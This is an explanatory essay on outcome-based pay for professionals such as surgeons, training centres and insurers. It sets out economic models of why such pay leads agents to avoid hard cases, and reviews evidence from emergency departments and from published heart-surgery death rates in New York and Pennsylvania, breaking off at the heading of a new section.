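# Outcome-based pay for professionals and the avoidance of hard cases

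## Outcome-based pay and what makes a case hard

Outcome-based pay is any reward or penalty that depends on the results of a professional's work. It can be money, such as a share of winnings, but it can also be a published ranking or the loss of a licence. Heart surgeons, transplant centres, trial lawyers, health insurers, schools and family doctors all work under some version of it. It is appealing because most people would rather pay for success than for hours. But many professionals also have a say in which cases they take or which cases count. A surgeon, for example, can lower a death rate either by operating better or by declining to operate on the sickest patients.

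In these arrangements, economists call the party that wants the work done the principal and the party that does it the agent. The agent knows more about each case. The principal may be a patient, a client, an employer or a government department.

### Why principals pay for results

A principal who could watch and judge the agent's work would have little reason to tie pay to outcomes. As Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings' *Bengt Holmström and the Black Box of the Firm* explains, the principal could pay a wage and stop paying when the effort stopped. Professional work rarely allows this. A client sees the verdict but not how carefully the lawyer read the file, and most patients could not judge the quality of an operation even if they watched it.

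In his Nobel lecture on incentive contracts, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) models the result of an agent's work as x = e + ε, where e is the agent's effort and ε is everything else that affects the result, including luck and measurement error. The principal sees only x, so pay can depend only on x.

Local knowledge is another reason to pay for results. *The Performance of Performance Standards* (Heckman, Heinrich and colleagues, 2011), a book on American job training programmes, argues that if a legislature wrote rules on whom to train and how, the rules would need excessive detail or would fit clients badly, because clients differ so much. A target for results leaves staff free to use what they know, and usually also to choose whom they serve.

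### The main forms

The simplest form of outcome-based pay is a bonus per success, such as a fixed sum that a government pays a contractor for each unemployed client who finds work. Heckman and colleagues note that Australia and the Netherlands have used employment contracts in which the whole payment depends on performance. A common variant pays only when the success rate exceeds a threshold. A training centre might get extra budget if more than 60 percent of its former trainees have jobs soon after the course, and nothing extra if 59 percent do.

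A surgeon's death rate can be published without being tied to pay. A health department reports the share of each surgeon's bypass patients who died, and patients, colleagues and hospital managers read it. Any such rate depends heavily on its denominator, which is the set of cases counted, and on the case mix, which is the make-up of the agent's cases by difficulty. If 8 of a surgeon's 200 patients die, the rate is 4 percent. Leaving out ten very sick patients, four of whom died, lowers it to 2.1 percent with no change in anyone's care. Case mix matters because a surgeon who loses 8 of 100 very sick patients may well be better than one who loses 2 of 100 fairly healthy ones.

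A harsher form is to close organisations whose results fall below a standard. In the United States, each organ procurement organisation recovers organs from deceased donors in its own territory. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that certifies these organisations, sorts them into three tiers by their rates of donation and transplantation. CMS's *Organ Procurement Organizations (OPOs) Conditions for Coverage Revisions* (2026) proposes that an organisation would lose any territory where its results were in the bottom tier, and would lose its certification if its results were in the bottom tier in all its territories.

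Some lawyers are instead paid a share of the award. A lawyer whose share is a third earns $30,000 from a $90,000 award and nothing if the case fails, however many hours the work took.

The last form is capitation, a fixed payment per person covered, whatever that person's care costs. The outcome that counts here is the cost. Suppose an insurer receives $6,000 a year for each member. A member who needs $1,000 of care leaves a surplus of $5,000, and one who needs $40,000 leaves a loss of $34,000. Newhouse (1996), in *Reimbursing Health Plans and Health Providers*, points out that the insurer has a strong incentive to avoid waste because it keeps whatever it does not spend, but that if the payment is the same for everyone, it also has the strongest possible incentive to attract healthy people and avoid sick ones.

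### Who bears the luck

All five forms involve risk shifting, which means the agent bears the consequences of luck. A surgeon on a fixed salary loses nothing after a bad month, but one whose death rate is published may have their reputation damaged. Suppose equally good surgeons each treat 100 patients a year, and every patient has a 3 percent chance of dying. By chance alone, about one surgeon in twelve will record six or more deaths in a given year, at least double the expected number. About one in five will record one death or none.

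In *Uncertainty and the Welfare Economics of Medical Care*, Arrow (1963) traced medicine's special economic problems to uncertainty about who falls ill and whether treatment works.

Most agents dislike risk, so they will want higher average pay to accept it, and in Holmström's model the principal bears that cost. The principal also keeps some of the risk. The National Audit Office's *Outcome-based payment schemes* (2015), a review of payment by results in British government, warned departments that a provider might still fail to meet the scheme's aims. If that happens, the department may save its money, but the unemployed clients still have no work.

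American organ procurement organisations make the standard complaint about risk shifting. Their trade association, AOPO, argues in its *Response to CMS OPO Rule Proposed Revisions* (2026) that much of what decides a transplant is outside their control, including the donor hospital's practices and transplant centres' willingness to accept an organ. AOPO, which is an interested party, has projected that organisations serving 71.5 percent of the US population would face automatic decertification or have to compete for their territories by the end of 2026. CMS instead stresses the improvement between 2021 and 2023, when the number of organisations in the bottom tier fell from 24 to 10. The organisations' current agreements expire in January 2027, though CMS (2026) has said it will grant extensions where a handover needs more time. According to Law360's *Organ Procurement Rule Could Spur 'Perverse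 Incentives'*, a Florida judge had by October 2026 approved a new federal rule meant to remove poor performers.

Holmström's remedy for luck is to use more information. An extra signal improves the contract if and only if it provides information about what the agent did beyond what the result already provides. A patient's age and illness before surgery can do this, because they help distinguish a bad outcome caused by poor work from one caused by the patient's condition beforehand. Risk adjustment applies this idea by correcting results for the recorded difficulty of the cases.

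In the equation x = e + ε, however, the agent controls only e. An agent who can choose cases also controls part of ε, and can reduce risk by turning away the people most likely to do badly for reasons outside the agent's control. Civil Service World's *Watchdog* reports that the British auditors warned that badly designed schemes can lead providers to neglect groups that are harder to help.

### Two meanings of "hard"

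People call a case hard either because a good outcome is unlikely even with good service or because service makes little difference. An agent's score depends on how likely a good outcome is, so for outcome-based pay, a hard case is one with a low chance of a good measured outcome. How much the service helps is a separate quantity, called the gain.

The gain from a service is Y₁ − Y₀, where Y₁ is a person's outcome with the service and Y₀ is the same person's outcome without it. For example, a training centre might have one place left and two applicants, Anna and Ben. Anna has an 80 percent chance of finding work without the course and an 82 percent chance with it. Ben's chances are 20 percent and 45 percent. The course would raise Ben's chance by 25 percentage points and Anna's by only 2, but a centre that must report how many trainees found jobs would expect to report better results by admitting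 Anna.

Paying for the gain is difficult because nobody observes Y₀ for a person who took the course. Estimating it takes a comparison group, experts and often years of waiting, and Heckman and colleagues add that the estimates tend to lead to disputes over method or over the politics of assigning people at random. Counting how many trainees have jobs a few months later is quick and cheap, so most performance standards use levels of achievement (Y₁).

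In the American training data, most of the variation in trainees' outcomes came from differences in how they would have fared without the training. Caseworkers predicted those differences reasonably well but predicted the gains from training poorly, so they were much better at identifying who would raise the centre's score than who would benefit from its help.

Heart disease offers real cases of the same distinction. The SHOCK Investigators (1999), in *Early revascularization in acute myocardial infarction complicated by cardiogenic shock*, studied patients whose hearts, after a heart attack, could no longer pump enough blood. They assigned 152 at random to emergency revascularisation, which means reopening or bypassing the blocked arteries, and 150 to initial treatment with drugs and other support. After six months 50.3 percent of the revascularisation group had died, against 63.1 percent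 of the others. Half the patients died even with the better treatment, and it still saved about 13 lives per hundred. (At thirty days the difference was 9.3 points, small enough to be chance.)

In patients with stable coronary disease, however, an early invasive strategy made little difference to survival in a long follow-up of the ISCHEMIA trial. Over a median of 5.7 years, 12.7 percent of the patients given that strategy died, against 13.4 percent of those who started on medication alone, a difference that could easily be due to chance, The Hospitalist reported. A sister trial enrolled patients who also had advanced kidney disease. They died at high rates, and the invasive strategy had made no significant difference to survival after five years, according to CRTonline's *Revascularization Still Shows No Benefit vs. Conservative Strategy in Stable CAD Patients*.

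| | Large gain from the service | Small gain from the service |
|---|---|---|
| **Good prospects with the service** | A healthy 20-year-old with a burst appendix: very likely to live with surgery, in grave danger without treatment | A patient with stable coronary disease: likely to be alive in five years with or without an early procedure |
| **Poor prospects with the service** | A heart-attack patient in cardiogenic shock: about 50 in 100 die with early revascularisation, about 63 without | A patient with stable coronary disease and advanced kidney disease: a high risk of death with or without the procedure |

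A surgeon worried about their death rate will welcome both patients in the top row and avoid both in the bottom row, with disastrous results for the patient in shock.

Patients like that one should be common wherever a treatment cuts everyone's risk by the same proportion. *Multivariable risk prediction can greatly enhance the statistical power of clinical trial subgroup analysis* gives the example of a treatment that halves risk, saving 20 in 100 people who start with a 40 percent risk and 2 in 100 who start with a 4 percent risk. Starting risks do differ this much in large trials, where the riskiest quarter of patients often has 5 to 20 times as many bad outcomes as the safest quarter, according to *Assessing and reporting heterogeneity in treatment effects in clinical trials*.

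A trial of coordinated care for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, shows this pattern. Under usual care, 31.0 percent of the highest-risk quarter of patients died over about two years, compared with 4.6 percent of the lowest-risk quarter. *Integrated care in patients with atrial fibrillation* reports that coordinated care lowered the death rate by 12.0 points in the highest-risk quarter and by 3.3 points in the lowest, where the true effect could have been nil. A clinic offering coordinated care would therefore record about 19 deaths per hundred high-risk patients and about one per hundred low-risk patients. If it replaced a hundred high-risk patients with a hundred low-risk ones, its record would look much better, but it would prevent about nine fewer deaths. Similarly, de Boer, Barnes and colleagues (2011), who pooled trials of heart-attack treatment in *High-risk patients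 with ST-elevation myocardial infarction derive greatest absolute benefit*, found that emergency angioplasty had the largest absolute benefit for the patients at highest risk.

This tendency has exceptions. Patients with a high starting risk do not benefit more if the treatment does not reduce that risk, as the kidney patients show. In a trial of stenting for people with weakened hearts, *Impact of baseline risk of death or hospitalization on effectiveness of revascularization* reports no statistical evidence that the effect depended on the patient's starting risk. Selby, Maas and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Modeling of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects in RCTs*, reviewed 65 reports that looked for differences in who benefits, and judged that 24 had found credible and clinically important ones.

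Outside medicine, the people with the best prospects may instead be the ones who gain most from help. Heckman and colleagues cite evidence that trainees with the best prospects also tended to gain more from job training. Where this is true, a centre that picks likely successes loses little total gain, and may increase it if its staff would otherwise have favoured the people with the worst prospects. Those people still go without help, which matters if the programme exists for them. The harm from avoiding hard cases therefore depends on how people's prospects relate to their gains in each line of work.

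### When turning a case away is proper

Refusing a case is proper when the service would bring the person little or no gain, or when someone else could do more for them and will take the case. A shortage of places can also justify refusing someone if the place goes to a person who would gain more. Even a training centre that aimed only to maximise total gain would turn people away once its budget ran out.

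A futile operation is the clearest example, because the patient takes on the pain and danger of surgery and gets nothing for it. Doctors have often performed procedures they should have refused. Newhouse cites a 1987 study by Mark Chassin and colleagues, which found that three common procedures brought the patient no benefit or did harm in a sixth to a third of cases. Those doctors were paid a fee per service, so they earned money from each pointless procedure. Pay that depends on results would at least have given them a reason to hesitate over the riskier ones.

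Lawyers have a similar duty to refuse claims that have no basis in fact or law. The client has nothing to gain from pursuing such a claim, and refusing it also spares the defendant and the court a needless case. A lawyer paid a share of the award has good reason to refuse, because the expected fee is close to zero. But the same lawyer may also refuse a sound claim that would cost too much to prove, which harms the client.

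Whether a referral helps the patient depends on whether the next surgeon will operate. A general surgeon who sends a patient with a rare tumour to a specialist centre has probably helped that patient. But if the specialists also decline, to protect their own death rate, the patient is left without an operation. Newhouse describes the equivalent problem in insurance, where costly members may find no plan that serves them properly when every plan has the same reason to avoid them.

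A proper refusal and an improper one can look identical to an outsider. Suppose a surgeon turns down two heart patients, one in cardiogenic shock and one with stable disease and failing kidneys. Both have poor prospects, so the surgeon can truthfully write "high risk" in both files, and either refusal helps keep the surgeon's published death rate down. Refusing the patient with failing kidneys probably doesn't shorten that patient's life, but refusing the patient in shock removes a real chance of survival unless another surgeon takes the case at once.

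## Why an agent paid on outcomes gains by avoiding hard cases

### The acceptance threshold

Suppose a contract pays an agent b for each success and charges c for each failure. Serving a case costs the agent e in time and effort, and declining one costs and earns nothing. If a case has a probability p of success, accepting it brings the agent, on average,

pb − (1 − p)c − e.

An agent who cares only about average income accepts when this sum is at least zero, which means when

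p ≥ (c + e) / (b + c).

The fraction on the right is the acceptance threshold, the chance of success below which the agent does better by declining.

Suppose the government pays the training centre $1,000 for each trainee who finds a job and takes back $500 for each who does not, and the course costs the centre $200 per trainee. The centre breaks even on a trainee whose chance of finding work is 700/1,500, or about 47 percent. Anna, who has an 82 percent chance after the course, brings the centre $530 on average. Ben, who has a 45 percent chance, loses it $25 on average, so the centre turns him away, although he stands to gain far more from the course than she does.

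The formula has no term for the gain from the course, so the centre would have the same reason to refuse Ben if his chance without the course were 5 percent instead of 20.

Larger penalties raise the threshold. With no penalty it would be 20 percent and the centre would take Ben, while a $2,000 penalty would make it 73 percent. Larger rewards lower the threshold, so a reward of $2,000 per job with the original $500 penalty would make it 28 percent. A fee that the agent keeps whatever happens, such as a surgeon's fee for operating, works like lowering e.

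### Judging an agent on an average

Many agents are judged on a rate, such as the share of a surgeon's patients who die, with no price set on each case. Suppose an agent has n cases with an average chance of success m. Adding a case with chance p moves the expected success rate from m to (nm + p)/(n + 1), a change of (p − m)/(n + 1). This is negative whenever p is below m, so even a case that will very probably go well lowers the expected success rate if its chance of success is below the agent's current average.

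Suppose a surgeon has 100 patients. Ninety have a 1 percent risk of dying from the operation, and ten have a 15 percent risk. The surgeon should expect 0.9 deaths in the larger group and 1.5 in the smaller one, for an overall death rate of 2.4 percent. If the surgeon refuses the ten high-risk patients, the expected rate falls to 1.0 percent. To lower the rate as much by operating better, the surgeon would have to prevent more than half of the expected deaths.

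Suppose the ten patients each face a 40 percent risk of death without surgery, and nobody else will operate. Refusing them raises expected deaths in this group from 1.5 with surgery to 4, an increase of 2.5. Among all 100 people who came to the surgeon, expected deaths rise from 2.4 to 4.9, while the surgeon's published death rate falls by more than half.

Refusing the worst cases also raises the standard for the rest. A patient with a 2 percent risk improves the surgeon's average when it is 2.4 percent, but worsens it once refusals have brought it down to 1.0 percent. A surgeon who cared only about the average would keep refusing patients until only the safest one was left. The income and reputation that come from doing many operations usually prevent this.

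Mak (2017), in *Provider Performance Reports and Consumer Welfare*, modelled two providers, each either good or bad, who know their own quality when patients do not. A treatment's outcome is the provider's quality plus a term for the patient's health. Next year's patients choose between the providers based on this year's average outcome and number of cases. A bad provider who receives many requests can therefore turn away the sickest patients and end up with the same average and volume as a good provider who received few requests.

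The good provider then also has a reason to drop sick patients, because it wants to look better than the imitator. Both providers lose the patients they turn away, so dumping benefits them only if a bad report would drive away many patients later. Mak finds more dumping when the reports leave out the number of cases, since readers then can't see that a provider's caseload has shrunk.

### Cut-offs and small numbers

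A pass/fail cut-off changes which agents have reason to be selective. Suppose the training centre whose bonus depends on placing more than 60 percent of its trainees has so far placed 59 out of 98. If it takes one more trainee, who has a 20 percent chance of finding work, it has an 80 percent chance of finishing at 59 out of 99, just under the cut-off, and losing the whole bonus. A centre that has placed 75 out of 98 can take the same person without risking its bonus, and so can one that has placed 40, because it has already lost its bonus.

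When the cut-off applies to each case rather than to the agent's overall rate, as with a pass mark in a school test, the agent tends to focus effort on the cases just below it.

Cut-offs can also discourage selection. In Mak's model, a rating too coarse to show small differences in performance can eliminate dumping while still giving patients some information about quality. Whether a cut-off encourages or discourages selection depends on how many agents are close enough to it for one or two cases to move them across.

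Luck makes an agent near a penalty threshold more cautious, especially when the agent has few cases. Suppose a hospital suspends any surgeon whose death rate reaches 5 percent in a year, and a surgeon has 90 patients with a 1 percent risk of death and ten with a 15 percent risk. The surgeon's expected death rate is 2.4 percent, but the chance of five or more deaths is still about 8.5 percent. Refusing the ten high-risk patients cuts the chance of suspension to about 0.2 percent. Those ten account for 59 percent of the variance in the surgeon's number of deaths. The variance for a patient with risk p is p(1 − p), which is about thirteen times as large at a 15 percent risk as at 1 percent.

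Holmström and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, give a formula for what this uncertainty costs an agent who dislikes risk. If pay changes by α for each unit of measured performance, and luck gives that measure a variance of σ², the agent would give up ½rα²σ² of income to remove the uncertainty, where r measures how strongly the agent dislikes risk. Doubling the pay per unit of measured performance therefore quadruples the cost.

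For a death rate, σ² shrinks as the number of patients grows. If every patient has a 3 percent risk, the standard deviation of the yearly rate is 1.2 percentage points for a surgeon with 200 patients and 3.8 points for one with 20. A surgeon who operates rarely therefore has much more to fear from a single death than one who operates often, and more reason to refuse a doubtful case.

### Ellis's two competing providers

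Ellis (1998), in *Creaming, Skimping and Dumping*, examines how the method of payment affects which patients a healthcare provider treats and how much care it gives them. In the model, two providers compete for patients whose illnesses differ in severity. Each chooses how much service to offer at each level of severity, taking the other's choices as given. Ellis compares the resulting service levels with those that would be best for society.

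Ellis distinguishes three departures from that ideal. Skimping is giving high-severity patients too little service, and dumping is avoiding them outright. Ellis uses "creaming" to mean giving low-severity patients too much service in order to attract them, whereas most writers use the word for any attempt to seek out easy cases.

Under cost-based payment, the payer reimburses whatever the provider spends. Extra service attracts patients at no cost to the provider, so both providers give every patient too much. They also welcome severely ill patients, who are the most profitable if the payer adds a percentage on top of costs (Healthcare Economist, *HC Economist Models*, 2006).

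Prospective payment means a price set in advance. The best-known case, described by Newhouse, is Medicare, the American public insurer for older people. Since fiscal 1984 it has paid hospitals a lump sum per admission that depends on the diagnosis. As under capitation, the hospital keeps whatever it does not spend and bears the loss on any patient who costs more than the payment.

Suppose two providers compete under such a price, with a payment of $10,000 per patient, and the right care costs $4,000 for a mild case and $25,000 for a severe one. A mild patient given the right care brings in a surplus of $6,000. Each provider therefore adds comforts and extra tests to draw mild patients from the other, and spending on them rises above $4,000. On a severe patient, a provider loses every dollar it spends beyond $10,000, and a reputation for treating severe illness well would attract more such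 patients. Both providers therefore offer far less than $25,000 of care. This is Ellis's result for prospective payment, in which providers cream the mild cases and skimp on the severe ones.

In a related model by Meltzer and Chung, which Healthcare Economist describes, quality above the required minimum falls steadily as severity rises and reaches zero for every patient on whom the hospital loses money.

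Ellis also finds that dumping always comes with skimping. If a provider refuses every patient above a certain severity, the patients just below that cutoff must bring in almost no profit, or the provider would have set the cutoff higher. Better service for these patients would cost money and attract more patients who bring in almost no profit, so the provider gives them too little. A hospital that turns away its costliest patients is therefore probably also under-serving the slightly less costly ones it keeps, and a count of refusals would not include them. Skimping can also happen without dumping, for instance where the law forbids refusals.

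The two are hard to tell apart in hospital accounts because both lower average spending per patient. Ellis and McGuire (1996) developed a method for separating them and applied it to psychiatric patients in New Hampshire on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes. The method estimates how much of a change in average spending comes from treating the same kinds of patients differently, how much from admitting different patients, and how much from patients moving between hospitals with different treatment habits.

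### Tasks that the principal measures unequally

In Ellis's model, providers skimp because service costs them money. A bonus per success, by contrast, rewards an hour of work according to how much it raises the chance of success. Once a training centre has admitted both Anna and Ben, it therefore has good reason to work on Ben, since he responds to help. Under such a bonus, skimping becomes a problem when the measure leaves out most of what a person could gain.

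Holmström and Milgrom study an agent who divides effort between tasks when the principal can measure only some of them. One of their examples is paying teachers according to pupils' test scores. Tests capture basic skills but not curiosity or creative thinking, and an hour a teacher spends on one may be an hour lost to the other. If the teacher does not mind risk, the best reward for the measured task is

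α₁ = B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂).

Here B₁ is the value to the principal of a little more effort on the measured task, and B₂ is the value of a little more effort on the unmeasured one. The C terms come from the agent's costs, and their ratio is the amount of unmeasured effort the agent gives up for each extra unit of measured effort. If an extra hour of drilling replaces a full hour of discussion, and the discussion was worth just as much, the best bonus is zero.

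They also prove the stronger result that a fixed wage is the best contract, even for an agent who is indifferent to risk, if three conditions hold. The agent will willingly do a certain amount of work for a fixed wage, effort can move freely between two tasks, and the whole job is worthless if the unmeasured task gets no effort. Under these conditions, even a small bonus pulls all the effort towards the measured task.

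Holmström and Milgrom apply the same reasoning to building contracts. Although delays are common and disruptive, homeowners rarely pay a builder extra for finishing on time, while commercial clients often do. In their view, this is because commercial clients can specify and check the quality of the work, so a builder who hurries cannot cut corners unnoticed.

An employment adviser might earn a bonus for placing clients in jobs within six months. A client who cannot read could gain a great deal from the adviser's help and still be out of work by then. The bonus depends on the clients who are nearly ready for a job, so the adviser gives the one who cannot read only a brief interview now and then, which people in employment programmes call parking. Holmström and Milgrom would split the work, giving one employee the tasks that are easy to measure, with strong incentives, and another employee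 the rest, with weaker ones.

### What weakens the incentive

Few professionals care only about their income. Suppose the training centre's staff would give up $a to get a job for someone who would otherwise not have one. Raising Ben's chance of a job by 25 percentage points is then worth $0.25a to them. This outweighs the centre's $25 loss if a is more than 100, so a fairly weak sense of duty would be enough to get him admitted.

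That calculation assumes the centre has an empty place. If admitting Ben means turning Anna away, the centre gives up $555 for 23 more points of gain (his 25 less her 2), and the staff would choose him only if a exceeded about $2,400. The centre therefore gives up much less money by acting on professional ethics when it has spare capacity. Spare capacity helps less when the agent is judged on an average rate, because a hard case lowers that rate whether or not it displaces anyone.

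Economists have long included ethics in their models of doctors. In *Provider Behavior Under Prospective Reimbursement* (Ellis and McGuire, 1986), the doctor weighs the patient's benefit against the hospital's profit, and prospective payment can lead to too little care if the doctor gives the patient's benefit too little weight. How much weight real doctors give it is an empirical question. Newhouse accepts that medical ethics may restrain doctors, but says few economists think money has no influence on doctors' decisions. Fear of lawsuits is a weak substitute for ethics, since by the estimate Newhouse cites, probably fewer than 5 percent of cases of medical negligence lead to a claim.

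Chen and Lakdawalla found that when doctors supplied more care, the increase was often larger for wealthier patients than for poorer ones, according to a review by Acquatella, Chen and colleagues (2025).

Selecting cases also takes work. An agent has to identify the hard cases, then refuse them without breaking the rules too openly or persuade people to go elsewhere. Socha-Dietrich and Zweifel (2014), in *Creaming and Dumping*, include this effort in a model of public hospitals that send some of their waiting patients to private clinics. A salaried hospital doctor can reduce future work by steering severe cases to the clinics, but steering takes time, so it helps the doctor only if an hour of it saves more than an hour of treatment. Doctors who also work in a private clinic want the mild cases sent there instead. In the model, these doctors start selecting only once private practice makes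 up a large enough part of their work, and the two groups' efforts partly cancel out.

Socha-Dietrich and Zweifel offer no data on how much effort it takes to select cases in practice. The effort must vary a great deal. A lawyer may need days to judge whether a claim is sound, while a doctor can spot the easy cases at a glance if a nurse has already sorted the list by urgency.

### Emergency doctors who choose easy patients when busy

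KC, Staats and colleagues (2017) observed selection directly in *Task Selection and Workload*, a study of more than 90,000 visits over two years to the emergency department of a large hospital on the American East Coast. A triage nurse assessed each arriving patient, and the doctors then picked their next patient from a shared electronic queue. The queue let the researchers reconstruct who was waiting at each choice and how many patients the doctor already had. They counted patients with less acute conditions, 18 percent of the total, as easy.

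Each additional patient already in a doctor's care raised the odds of picking an easy patient next by 18 percent. This increase is modest, so a doctor who would otherwise pick an easy patient 18 percent of the time would pick one about 21 percent of the time. But doctors had an average of 4.3 patients at once, and often several more, so the effect could build up over a busy shift. The comparison adjusted for differences between doctors and for the hour, day and month.

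This is good evidence that pay is not the only reason for avoiding hard cases. A doctor's workload changes from hour to hour but the terms of employment don't, so pay alone cannot explain why the same doctor chose differently when busy. Some of the choices may also have been sensible, since a doctor with eight patients may be right to leave the sickest newcomer to a colleague with two.

The habit did not seem to help in the long run. KC and colleagues split the doctors in half by how strongly they turned to easy patients when busy. The half with the stronger tendency took 5.6 percent longer per patient, after adjustment for difficulty. They also generated about 0.29 fewer billing units per patient, against an average of 5.15. These comparisons between doctors are weaker evidence than the hour-by-hour choices, because being slow may be what leads some doctors to pick easy patients when the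 queue grows.

The published version of *Task Selection and Workload* (2020) uses six years of data and reaches a similar conclusion. Doctors who favoured easy patients seemed to treat more people per shift, but they completed less work once the researchers adjusted for its complexity. Doctors who chose easier tasks also tended to improve less in speed over time.

Both versions add laboratory experiments meant to explain the doctors' behaviour. The working paper attributes it to the good feeling of finishing a task, and the published paper to fatigue and a sense of progress. Neither explanation deserves much weight. Francesca Gino was responsible for the laboratory work, and none of her three co-authors has ever had its raw data, according to Many Co-Authors, a website where Gino's collaborators record where their joint data came from. Gino took no part in collecting or analysing the hospital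 data.

The wish to go home on time also has an effect. Chan (2015), in *The Efficiency of Slacking Off*, found that emergency doctors accepted fewer patients near the end of a shift. They spent less time on the patients they did accept then, and treating those patients cost more. Within an hour after their normal finishing time, the doctors were willing to use hospital resources worth eight times their market wage to protect their free time.

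Some doctors will therefore avoid difficult patients even before anyone publishes a death rate or offers a bonus. A study of outcome-based pay has to show that they do so more often after the scheme begins, or more often than similar doctors elsewhere without one.

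## Refusing high-risk patients when surgeons' death rates are published

Heart bypass surgery allows both comparisons, because New York and Pennsylvania began publishing surgeons' death rates in the early 1990s and most other states did not. The surgeon uses a blood vessel from elsewhere in the patient's body to carry blood around a blocked heart artery. Surgeons usually schedule these operations in advance, so they have time to assess a patient and decline to operate.

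### What the two states published

New York's health department first released figures on hospitals. On 5 December 1990 *The New York Times* printed the number of bypass operations and the risk-adjusted death rate at every hospital in the state that performed them, as Zhang (2011) recounts in *Are Two Report Cards Better than One?*. The department had not planned to release figures on individual surgeons, but *Newsday*, a Long Island newspaper, sued for them under the Freedom of Information Law and printed them in December 1991.

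From 1992 the department published figures for both hospitals and surgeons every year. A hospital's figures covered one year and a surgeon's covered three, and the department left out surgeons who had done fewer than 200 operations in those three years. Each entry gave the actual death rate, the rate expected from the patients' recorded condition, a margin of error, and a flag if the result was significantly better or worse than the state's. A hospital or surgeon with a death rate far above the state average could face a review and be asked to stop operating for a while.

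Pennsylvania's reports named both hospitals and surgeons from November 1992. In later years, the state rated every surgeon with at least 30 operations as having more deaths than expected, fewer, or about the expected number, according to *Comparing the Impact of Online Ratings and Report Cards on Patient Choice*. Luck can affect a surgeon's rating more with a minimum of 30 operations than with New York's minimum of 200.

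Both states adjusted death rates for patients' recorded illnesses, which should have removed much of the reason to refuse sick patients. But surgeons can see things that a database leaves out. It may record two patients as diabetic when one has much worse diabetes, and a surgeon who declines the sicker patient can expect a lower published death rate.

### What surgeons and cardiologists reported

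In 1995 Schneider and Epstein (1996) surveyed a random half of Pennsylvania's cardiologists and heart surgeons for *Influence of Cardiac-Surgery Performance Reports on Referral Practices and Access to Care*. Of the surgeons who replied, 63 percent said the state's guide to surgeons' death rates had made them less willing to operate on severely ill patients. Of the cardiologists, who refer patients to surgeons, 59 percent said it had become harder to find a surgeon for severely ill patients who needed a bypass.

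For *Public reporting of surgical mortality* (1999), Burack and colleagues sent an anonymous questionnaire to all 150 heart surgeons in New York in 1997, and 104 (69 percent) replied. Of those who replied, 62 percent had refused at least one high-risk bypass patient in the previous year, mainly because of public reporting. Yet 70 percent said their practice had not changed. Perhaps surgeons who had turned away one or two patients did not think of that as a change. If so, we can learn little from the 62 percent figure about how many patients went without an operation.

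Surgeons who performed fewer than 100 bypasses a year were more likely to have refused a patient, as were those with less than ten years in practice. This fits the fact that a single death raises a surgeon's death rate more when the surgeon has done fewer operations.

Respondents to both surveys had reason to complain about the report cards and may have overstated the harm they do. In Pennsylvania, 79 percent of respondents thought the risk adjustment was inadequate. The surveys also could not show whether the refused patients found another surgeon, or whether those who did not were worse off.

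### Following everyone who had a heart attack

Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003) tried to answer those questions in *Is More Information Better?*, using Medicare records from 1987 to 1994. Their data covered about 1.77 million older Americans admitted to hospital with a new heart attack and about 970,000 who had a bypass.

Surgical records leave out the patients whom surgeons refuse, including those who die because they did not have an operation. Dranove and colleagues therefore followed all heart-attack patients, whether or not they had surgery. Surgeons cannot control who has a heart attack, and almost everyone who survives the first moments goes to hospital. Heart-attack patients are also plausible candidates for surgery, since in 1994 about 16 percent of the older ones had a bypass within a year.

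The researchers compared the change in New York and Pennsylvania with the change over the same years in all other states. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes any fixed difference between states and any trend common to the whole country. It can still mislead if heart care in the two states was already changing differently from care in other states. As checks, they repeated the analysis with only Connecticut, Maryland and New Jersey for comparison, and again with a separate time trend for New York and Pennsylvania.

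Their main measure of how sick a patient was before treatment was what hospitals had spent on that patient in the previous year. The averages, after inflation, already show the main result:

| Average hospital spending per patient in the year before | 1990 | 1994 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bypass patients, New York and Pennsylvania | $4,850 | $4,511 | −7.0% |
| Bypass patients, Connecticut, Maryland and New Jersey | $5,015 | $4,934 | −1.6% |
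| Bypass patients, all other states | $3,657 | $3,660 | +0.1% |
| Heart-attack patients, New York and Pennsylvania | $3,110 | $3,373 | +8.5% |
| Heart-attack patients, Connecticut, Maryland and New Jersey | $3,055 | $3,318 | +8.6% |
| Heart-attack patients, all other states | $2,660 | $2,910 | +9.4% |

Heart-attack patients changed in much the same way everywhere, but surgeons in the two reporting states were operating on healthier people. After allowing for differences between hospitals, Dranove and colleagues estimated that bypass patients' severity of illness fell by 3.7 to 5.3 percent in those states relative to others.

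Overall, a heart-attack patient's chance of having a bypass within a year rose by 0.6 to 0.9 percentage points, from a base of about 13 percent. The whole increase was among patients who had not been in hospital during the year before their heart attack. The bypass rate hardly changed among the sicker patients who had been in hospital, and it fell by about one point in the comparison with neighbouring states. Sicker patients also had fewer angioplasties, in which a cardiologist opens the artery from inside with a balloon. The angioplasty rate for these patients fell by 1.5 to 1.7 points, from a base of 8.8 percent, although the bypass report cards did not count angioplasties.

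Some sick patients moved to different hospitals, which may have helped them. At non-teaching hospitals in the two states, the severity of bypass patients' illness fell by 11 to 19 percent, depending on the measure. At teaching hospitals it stayed about the same, and those hospitals treated sicker heart-attack patients than before. Dranove and colleagues interpret this as better matching of patients to hospitals, assuming that teaching hospitals are generally better and that sick patients gain most from good care.

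Sicker patients still fared worse overall. Their rate of readmission for heart failure rose by about 2 percentage points, while the rate for healthier patients fell by 0.2 points. About 9 percent of all heart-attack patients had such a readmission in 1994. Repeat heart attacks also increased among sicker patients. Their deaths within a year rose by a statistically significant 0.8 percentage points if the effect is assumed to have begun in 1993 in both states, but showed no clear rise if it is assumed to have begun in New York in 1991. Hospital spending per heart-attack patient rose by about 4 percent, though the increase was not significant when the comparison was limited to neighbouring states.

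The evidence that surgeons shifted towards healthier patients is strong because it held up against both sets of comparison states. The evidence on harm is harder to interpret. In the main estimates, angioplasties among sicker patients fell by less than two per hundred patients and bypasses barely fell, yet heart-failure readmissions rose by about two per hundred. Refusals could not explain all the extra readmissions even if every missing angioplasty had led to one. Dranove and colleagues suggest that delays and a general wariness of invasive treatment caused some of the harm, and they found that fewer patients received each procedure within a day of arrival. They also warn that their data cover at most the first four years of publication, before hospitals had much time to improve or weak surgeons to leave.

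California and Wisconsin also had report cards, but theirs counted everyone with a given illness, not only those who had an operation. Dranove and colleagues found no robust sign of patient selection in those states. But those reports relied on cruder hospital records, so doctors may have given them less attention.

### Evidence that publication improved surgery

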